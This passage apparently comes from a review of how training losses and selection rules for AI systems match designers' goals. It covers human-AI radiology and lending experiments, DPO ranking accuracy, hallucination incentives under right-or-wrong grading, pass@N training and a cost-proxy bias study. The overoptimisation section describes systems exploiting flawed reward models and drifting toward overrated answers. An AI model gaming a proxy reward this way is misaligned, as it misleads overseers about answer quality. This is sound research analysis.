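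Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists. The main analysis covered two broad findings, abnormal shadows in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. Its area was 0.85, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' raised the area to 0.88, so a perfect user would have benefited from using both sets of predictions.

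The radiologists did not achieve this gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent. Offering a random subset of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The average combines cases where the AI's predictions helped with cases where they did harm. They helped when the AI gave a disease a probability near zero and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

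Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how the radiologists formed their opinions:

log-odds of final opinion = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log-odds of own opinion

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives such a score to patients with the disease than to patients without it. An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and count only the information the AI adds to her own. In the best-fitting model, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both come from the same image.

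Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 percent and the AI's score has a likelihood ratio of 9. If her assessment and the score were independent, she should move to 69 percent. With the estimated weights, she moves only to 34 percent. But if the AI's score reflects a shadow that she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20 percent, so 34 percent is too high.

Giving the AI too little weight could not by itself explain the harm. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only when an ideal reasoner would change it too. To do worse with the AI, she must also misjudge what its prediction adds. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models, and only the one in which radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

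Next, they used the experimental data to calculate who should read each case. Most patients would do best with either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few with a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They did not test this allocation in a hospital. The experiment also used only one AI model, so it can't show whether different training would have helped the radiologists more. It does show that a designer who supplies informative probabilities can't count on the user to benefit from them.

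Users also differ in how much they benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI, and they cite later work in which those with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) had found the same in a controlled experiment that compared people of equal ability.

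Users' habits also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. These rates measure agreement with the tool, not accuracy, and mortality did not change. Even so, a model trained for the way radiologists used it in the first year would have suited them poorly in the second.

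### Changing what the user sees

If people give a prediction too little weight, a designer could exaggerate it. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people tended to disregard equivocal advice and decided better with an uncalibrated model than with a calibrated one. By contrast, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of 184 people solving logic puzzles by a reported 20 percent. The results are compatible if exaggeration helps only when it offsets a user's tendency to underreact. Exaggeration also requires the designer to show people false probabilities.

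Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested a way to strengthen a prediction without falsifying it. They replaced the exact score with a message about only whether the score is above a threshold. Autor and colleagues list this as a possible form of post-processing.

Less information can help a user who reasons badly. In an invented example, a loan officer averages her own estimate with the AI's, although hers adds nothing to it. She thinks an applicant has a 30 percent chance of repaying, and the AI's figure is 60 percent. Her average is 45 percent, so she wrongly refuses. If she is told only that the score is above 50 percent, and she knows that such applicants repay 80 percent of the time, her average is 55 percent and she approves. Withholding the exact score can also lead to a worse decision. If she rates an applicant at 10 percent and the AI's score is 95 percent, she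 would approve if she saw the exact score, because her average would be 52.5 percent. If she knew only that it was above 50 percent, her average would be 45 percent and she would refuse.

Dreyfuss and Hoong proved that if the designer knows the user's private information, some two-valued message always beats the exact score for a user who reasons imperfectly. Designers rarely know that information. They showed that without it, the best threshold is approximately the score at which an ideal reasoner who saw only the AI's score would switch decisions. This is the ordinary threshold rule, so the hospital with 99-to-1 costs would split the scores at 1 percent. The designer can therefore apply the costs after training and train the model with an unweighted loss.

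In the experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors read simplified versions of real applications. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the borrower repaid or refusing one that the borrower didn't. Both errors cost the same, so under the theory, the best threshold was 50 percent. Dreyfuss and Hoong assigned participants at random to see no AI score, the exact score, or a message about whether the score exceeded 30, 50 or 70 percent.

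The message with the 50 percent threshold led to the best decisions of all five conditions. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the exact score and 6 points higher than with no AI. Participants who saw this message also decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the exact score. Since the 30 and 70 percent thresholds did worse, simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

The setting favoured a simple message because the specialists' own judgement added no predictive value to the AI's score. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the message closed 40 percent of the gap to ideal reasoning, which implies that about 6 points remained. An ideal reasoner in this task would just follow the AI, so the AI alone would have outperformed the specialists under every condition. Radiologists, by contrast, often know the patient's history, and a two-way message would make it harder for them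 to weigh that history against the AI's evidence.

Using a statistical model of the participants, Dreyfuss and Hoong also predicted that choosing a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points to the 4 they measured.

An experiment on fact-checking by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky gave a different result. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that it showed no benefit from coarser AI information among online participants. The coarse version showed the average score within each range, and the participants were not specialists, so either difference could explain the disagreement. The current version of that work, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), reports that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. A designer who makes advice sound more decisive may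 therefore get more agreement but less independent checking.

### When detailed probabilities cost too much attention

Gans's separation theorem favours unweighted training, but he also proved a result that can reverse this recommendation when using a prediction takes attention.

In his model, a user can either ignore the tool and act on the base rate, or study its output and then make the best decision. Studying the output takes effort equal to λ × I. λ reflects how scarce her attention is, for instance because of time pressure or little training in statistics. I is the mutual information between the output and the outcome, which equals how much the model's posteriors lower the best achievable log loss compared with the base rate. A more informative model therefore takes more effort to use.

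Let V₀ and I₀ be the expected utility and information from the unweighted model, and V₁ and I₁ those from the weighted one. If the user finds both worth using and the weighted model is less informative, Gans shows that the weighted model is better for her exactly when:

λ > (V₀ − V₁) / (I₀ − I₁)

The ratio divides the decision value lost through weighting by the amount of information the person using the model no longer has to process. The weighted model can also be better for her when processing information is so burdensome that she would ignore the unweighted model.

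Gans gives no worked figures, so the following numbers are invented. One patient in five is ill, and a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the doctor should act when the risk of illness is above 25 percent. Without a model, the doctor sends everyone home, and the average harm per patient is 0.60, counting a false alarm as 1. The unweighted model gives a third of patients a risk of 1 percent, a third 9 percent, a sixth 30 percent and a sixth 70 percent. The weighted model has learned less, and gives two-thirds of patients a risk of 10 percent and the rest 40 percent. Before the cost of attention, the average harm is 0.27 with the unweighted model and 0.40 with the weighted one.

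The information is 0.177 for the unweighted model and 0.059 for the weighted one, so the doctor should prefer the weighted model once attention adds more than 0.133/0.118, or 1.13, units of harm per unit of information. The table gives the total harm, including the harm from attention. Its last column adds a third option, in which the designer keeps the unweighted model but shows only whether the risk is above 25 percent.

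| Price of attention | Unweighted model, exact risk | Weighted model | Unweighted model, two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.60 (ignored) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.60 (ignored) | 0.58 | 0.60 (ignored) |

At a price of 1.5, the weighted model beats the exact risks, but the two messages beat both. The messages leave out only distinctions that would not change the doctor's decision, such as the one between a 1 percent and a 9 percent risk. At higher prices, the weighted model does best because it conveys even less information than the messages.

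Gans stresses that the reversal depends on a limited choice of displays. If the weighted model's posteriors are a less informative version of the unweighted model's, a designer could in principle degrade the unweighted model's output to match the weighted model's. In that case, weighted training can never beat the best possible display of the unweighted model's output. Weighted training becomes attractive when the designer can't change the display or users wouldn't accept a change.

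The radiology experiment, which Gans cites as motivation, supports his premise only in part. The user in his model either ignores a prediction or uses it perfectly, whereas the radiologists used the predictions and made systematic errors. Seeing the AI's output slowed them by only 4 percent, so using it doesn't seem to take much time, though it may take mental effort that reading times don't capture. None of the experiments with radiologists or loan specialists measured the burden of attending to predictions or gave users a weighted and an unweighted model to compare, so the reversal remains a theoretical possibility.

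## Experiments with language models

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In next-word training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and training lowers the log loss on the actual next word. In preference tuning, a person chooses between two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

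In reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of negative loss, so the internal question is whether training reaches the highest attainable reward. The external question also depends on the post-processing step, which is how the system chooses an answer, because the model gives only a probability for each possible text. A system might sample one answer, or sample a hundred and keep the one that a second model rates highest. The same model can serve its designer well under one of these rules and badly under another.

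### Ranking answers as people do

The two standard methods of preference tuning are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF first trains a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. It then tunes the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model, which is the version before tuning. DPO skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is:

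−ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π(l)) − ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l))])

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities under the tuned model and the reference model, β controls how strongly the loss keeps π close to π_ref, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z).

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often tuned models give the preferred answer the higher probability, which they call ranking accuracy. On common preference data sets, most of the models they tested scored below 60 percent. They also worked out what perfect tuning would achieve. If a share α of raters prefer w, a perfectly tuned model satisfies:

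π(w)/π(l) = π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives A a tenth of B's probability. With a β of 1, perfect tuning raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 0.1 to 0.4, so the answer most raters like less is still more likely. With a β of 0.1, the ratio rises above 100,000.

The table compares four open models with this ideal on one validation set. The figures for perfect tuning are medians over a range of values of β.

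| Model | Ranking accuracy, adjusted for length | Perfect tuning, adjusted | Ranking accuracy, unadjusted | Perfect tuning, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. The unadjusted figures fall below that, probably because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have a lower total probability.

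These gaps of 19 to 59 percentage points don't by themselves establish an internal failure, because perfect tuning may be out of reach for a real model with limited data, and the developers may have tuned these models on quite different preferences. A second experiment avoids the latter problem by using the training data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tuned three models with DPO and tracked the pairs that each reference model had ranked wrongly. In Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, tuning had corrected fewer than 10 percent of these pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. The training loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

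This can happen because the DPO loss falls as a model improves on the reference model, even if the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. Before tuning, the loss on every pair is ln 2, or 0.693. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is higher than the preferred answer's by c, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc). With β = 0.1, that limit is 0.313 when c = 10 and 0.007 when c = 50. For a long answer, c = 10 is a mild error, since over 200 words it is a difference of about 5 percent in the average probability of each word.

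A model that ranks answers more accurately does not always write better ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers from Pythia 2.8B at different points in its tuning. The win rate, or share of comparisons the model's answers won, at first rose with ranking accuracy but later fell, while ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving. A designer who cares about the answers would therefore have done better to stop tuning earlier.

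Some later variants of DPO drop the reference model from the loss, so a low loss requires the model to rank the answers correctly, but correct ranking can still conflict with answer quality. Chen, Malladi and colleagues varied the reference model's influence on the loss and found that ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when that influence was strong. They recommend starting from a better reference model and collecting new preferences on the answers the model gives during tuning. Their measurements date from 2024 and cover models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

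### Right-or-wrong grading

Next-word training minimises a strictly proper loss and tends to produce calibrated models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a calibrated model will still state falsehoods. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the best prediction spreads probability over all 365 dates, and a model that picks one at random will almost always be wrong. Their theory ties the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Such a model could achieve a very low loss and still be a poor choice for anyone who wants true statements.

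The system could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, so an answer with even a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, can give an abstention partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer with some false statements.

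Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention still scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k, which is positive when:

p > k/(1 + k)

This is the hospital's threshold formula again, with a penalty of k for giving a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a right one. When k is zero, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right is better on average than not answering.

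The table gives average scores for an invented model whose answers are equally often 90, 60 and 30 percent likely to be right.

| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Each policy scores highest under one of the three penalties, although the model's knowledge is the same in each case. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that every test question state its threshold, t, and penalise errors by t/(1 − t) points. A single model can then do best at every threshold, because it is given the one that applies. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 75 percent as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 67 percent.) In effect, their proposal sets the penalty for an error in the instructions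 instead of in training, so a user can change it.

A designer can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, credit of k/(1 + k) for "I don't know" sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of k for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for abstaining in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, a model trained this way has one threshold built in, so a developer who later wanted a different balance between wrong answers and abstentions might have to retrain it.

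### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If the model states how confident it is, each user can set her own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence q with every answer. Their reward is:

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for the stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance of success, and among truthful statements it earns most by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

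Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, though it is also strictly proper. A certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn a reward of 0. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, and an honestly stated confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193, on average. The model would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best one had less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works with any bounded proper score, if the reward for correctness has enough weight.

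They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other tasks. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

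| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same model, with confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
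| The same model, with confidence from the probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Reward with the calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On a collection of mathematics problems, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where an average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy would still mislead a user who relied on a precise threshold.

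Much of the gain on HotpotQA could also be achieved without changing the reward. The separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained on the finished model's answers had a calibration error of 0.07, though it requires running a second large model. The probabilities of the answer's own words separated right from wrong answers better than any other method (0.72), but they were far too high. A recalibration curve fitted on a few hundred questions might correct them without changing how they rank the answers. On the other six tasks, however, the model trained with the calibration term was clearly the best at separating right from wrong answers. Training for confidence seems to help most when the designer has no labelled examples for calibrating the model afterwards.

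These results are compatible with Autor and colleagues' advice to keep the designer's weighting of errors out of training. The calibration term is a proper score that doesn't assume a particular weighting, so users can apply their own. A user who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a missed right one can apply a 75 percent threshold to the stated confidence, and another user can apply a 50 percent threshold to the same model. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward, correctness minus the Brier score, and also prompts the model for its confidence in its reasoning.

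### Sampling many answers

When a program can check answers, as with computer code or formal proofs, a system can sample many answers and keep one that passes. The designer then cares about the chance that at least one of N answers is right, called pass@N. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found that more training on log loss can lower the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is correct. They trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others, with the model answering directly, without writing out any working.

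| Passes through the training data | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries | About 4,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Training raised success on a single try by 3 points but lowered success with 256 tries by about 20 points. The pattern also appeared in a model with 70 billion parameters. As training went on, the model assigned increasing probability to its most probable answer to each test problem. That answer was usually wrong, so further tries mostly repeated the same mistake.

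Chen, Raventós and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so its success rate is 50 percent however many tries it gets. Another model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem on any given try. It does much worse with one try, but overtakes the first model at seven tries and reaches 81 percent at sixteen.

They blame log loss for favouring confident models and describe minimising it as equivalent to maximising success on a single try. Their own example contradicts this, because log loss on its two problems would favour the hedging model. The confident model gives the right answer to the second problem a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite, while the hedging model's is 2.3. The more likely cause is overfitting, in which repeated passes make the model confident about answers it has seen, and this confidence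 carries over to new problems, where it is unwarranted. If so, log loss on the test problems should have risen over the four passes, and the failure would be internal as well as external. A designer who planned to draw 256 answers could also have avoided most of the damage by stopping after the first pass.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues' remedy is to train on minus the logarithm of pass@N. This loss shifts training toward problems the system still fails and almost ignores those it will solve anyway. With 256 tries, a problem with a 0.1 percent chance of success per try gets 88 percent of the training signal it would get under log loss. At 5 percent per try, the system is almost certain to succeed at least once, and the problem gets only about 0.003 percent of that signal. They report better results than with log loss on the mathematics problems and on formal proofs.

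Here, a loss that reflects the decision rule helped. Correcting the ordinary model afterwards is harder than moving a threshold. With accurate probabilities, the ideal rule would submit the N most probable different answers instead of drawing at random, but a system can't easily list these when each answer is a long proof.

### Training for best-of-N selection

For most requests no program can check the answer, so systems often draw N answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. In an invented example, one model always writes answers of quality 0.6, and another writes answers of quality 0.3 or 0.8 with equal probability. The first is better on a single draw, averaging 0.60 against 0.55. With the best of four, the second averages 0.77. If an attacker repeats a request four times and uses the worst answer, the second averages only 0.33. The best model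 to train therefore depends on who selects from its answers and how.

*InfAlign* (2024) builds the selection rule into reinforcement learning. It calibrates the reward, transforms it to suit the selection rule, and trains on the result while penalising distance from the reference model. This improved win rates under best-of-N selection, or under repeated attacks, by up to 3 to 8 percent compared with ordinary training. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) instead trains a model to imitate the results of best-of-N in a single draw, which takes less computation than drawing many.

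More recent theoretical papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N because they use different objectives. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more pessimistic selection rule for imperfect reward models. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) objects that earlier analyses judged methods by expected true reward. It proves that, under mild conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate and earlier alternatives are not. A designer has to decide which measure reflects her utility. Win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is, so a model that is slightly better than its rival nine times in ten and disastrous the tenth time still has a win rate of 90 percent.

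### Over-optimised reward models

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some answers. The harder a system searches for a high score, the more often it finds these overrated answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. Further optimisation eventually lowered the gold score in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection.

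They measured optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-N, K is conventionally ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 for the best of 4 and 4.5 for the best of 256. For reinforcement learning, with d as the square root of K, the gold score followed:

R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and falls to zero at ln d = a/b. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, so a developer who lets K grow to about 7.4 times its best value loses all the gain from tuning.

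DPO has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula also fits GPT-4-judged win rates after tuning with DPO and similar methods. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact formula.

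Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With M comparisons, their theory limits the gain in true reward to roughly:

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The limit combines two arguments. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside them, so the system can do no better than find the best of the answers that raters compared. And a system that moves only a distance K from a model that ignores quality can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the data. Squaring the number of comparisons justifies only about twice the optimisation.

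To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best attainable gold score. A line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment shows that returns to data diminish sharply, but it barely distinguishes between the two formulas. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent. The gold model stood in for people, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new language model. They leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

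The proxy in their proof gives each answer its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Maximising it therefore maximises expected true reward, so more optimisation can stop helping but can't do harm on average. Over-optimisation, in which true reward declines, requires scores that are wrong in expectation for some answers. Suppose a reward model scores a familiar kind of answer at 2 and an unusual one at 3, but the average true rewards for answers with those features and scores are 1.8 and 0.9. Best-of-N picks the unusual answer, although calibrated scores would have ranked it second.

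### Gans on preference tuning

Gans treats RLHF as another way to put preferences into training, and best-of-N as the alternative that applies them afterwards. His earlier theorems cover classifiers that screen a language model's answers. A developer can train such a classifier on a strictly proper loss and change the cut-off when safety standards change. Tuning the language model itself needs a separate argument, because tuning is meant to raise the average quality of answers, whereas the posteriors in those theorems always average to the base rate.

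His first result assumes that the reward of each answer equals q, its probability of being acceptable. Ideal RLHF then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(q/λ) and rescales, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. This makes better answers more likely, so tuning can't lower the designer's utility if her utility rises with q. Reward models trained on pairs of answers give scores that reflect the odds that people prefer one answer to another, rather than the probability that an answer is acceptable. The result still holds if the score always rises with q for a given prompt. But it compares a single answer from each model, so it doesn't show that tuning beats best-of-N. It also assumes perfect optimisation, and the models that Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured were far from that.

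In his second result, Gans proves that a separated system does better than a tuned model if the designer's objective changes after training. Tuning with a small λ concentrates the model on answers that suit the weights used in training, such as a particular balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the designer may later want a different balance. However, the separated system can inspect every possible answer and pick the best, while the tuned model samples only one. This advantage would make the separated system better even if the objective never changed, though the difference would then vanish as λ approached zero.

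A fairer comparison limits both systems to the same number of draws. In an invented example, the original model gives a helpful answer 20 percent of the time, a harmless one 20 percent of the time and a mediocre one 60 percent of the time. The helpful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the harmless one has the reverse scores, and the mediocre one scores 0.4 on both. The developer tunes for helpfulness alone, with λ = 0.1. Best-of-4 selection ranks answers by whichever score the designer currently cares about.

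| System | Average helpfulness, if that is the objective | Average harmlessness, if that is the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one draw | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Original model, best of 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tuned model, one draw | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Tuned model, best of 4 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

While the objective stays the same, the original model needs 17 draws to match one draw from the tuned model. After the objective changes, the tuned model still produces the harmless answer, but only about once in 400 draws. Tuning is therefore attractive when the objective is stable and the system must respond with little compute, while selection is attractive when the objective may change. Gans reaches a similar practical conclusion and recommends a larger λ when the developer has to tune despite an uncertain objective.

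He also considers a reward that mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature, such as an answer's length. As λ falls, tuning favours the irrelevant feature more strongly and can lower the true acceptance rate. Applying preferences afterwards has the same problem, because best-of-N with the same faulty reward model favours the same feature, as Gao and colleagues' experiments showed. But the error is then easier to correct, because the developer can replace the reward model without retraining the language model.

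## Studies of deployed systems trained on a proxy target

A faulty reward model is one kind of proxy target, a stand-in for what the designer cares about. Outside language models, proxy targets are often records an organisation already keeps, such as bills, arrests or clicks. A model that predicts such a record as well as its data allow is internally aligned, but its predictions can still lead to bad decisions.

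Suppose a hospital fills a programme for its sickest patients by ranking everyone on predicted medical costs. Moving the cut-off changes how many patients the hospital selects but not their order, so the selection is right at every cut-off only if patients with higher predicted costs always have greater expected need. Penalising underestimates more heavily in the loss may not help either, because the model will predict higher costs but its target will still be cost.

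### Predicted costs and the need for care

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm trained on a proxy target. Health systems and insurers used it to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

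The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including her diagnoses, medications and costs but not her race, and predicted her total medical spending in the next. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues linked these scores to the health records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. They compared Black and White patients with the same score.

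| Patients with equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Actual cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost the following year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The costs differed by only 3 to 4 percent, so the algorithm was close to calibrated on cost for both groups. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the difference in diabetes alone corresponds to a 30 percent difference in mortality.

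The algorithm underestimated Black patients' need because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that poorer patients face, such as transport and time off work. They also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less, for historical reasons, and that doctors perceive them differently. A model that predicted costs accurately would reproduce the effects of these barriers.

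### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 percent of held-out patients whom each model ranked highest.

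| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the three models' performance on each outcome differed little compared with the near doubling in the share of Black patients. Yet the differences also matter to a designer who wants to reach the sickest patients. The model trained on chronic conditions captured about 41 percent more of these patients than the model trained on total costs, but 27 percent less of the spending.

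The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a different calculation. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This is equivalent to keeping the ranking by cost within each race but giving each race its own cut-off. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost also changes the ranking within each race, so the 26.7 percent share it produced is a better guide to the effect of changing the label.

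The simulation also shows that post-processing can partly correct a proxy if the designer has further information. Here she needs a measure of health to choose the two cut-offs, because she can't tell from predicted costs how far apart to set them. Another simulation in the study kept the hospital's enrolment rate at each level of predicted cost, but enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health at that level. Black patients then made up 26.9 percent of the programme, compared with 19.2 percent of the patients the hospital actually enrolled. Choosing patients at random at each level would have given 18.3 percent, so doctors' own judgement had corrected little of the bias.

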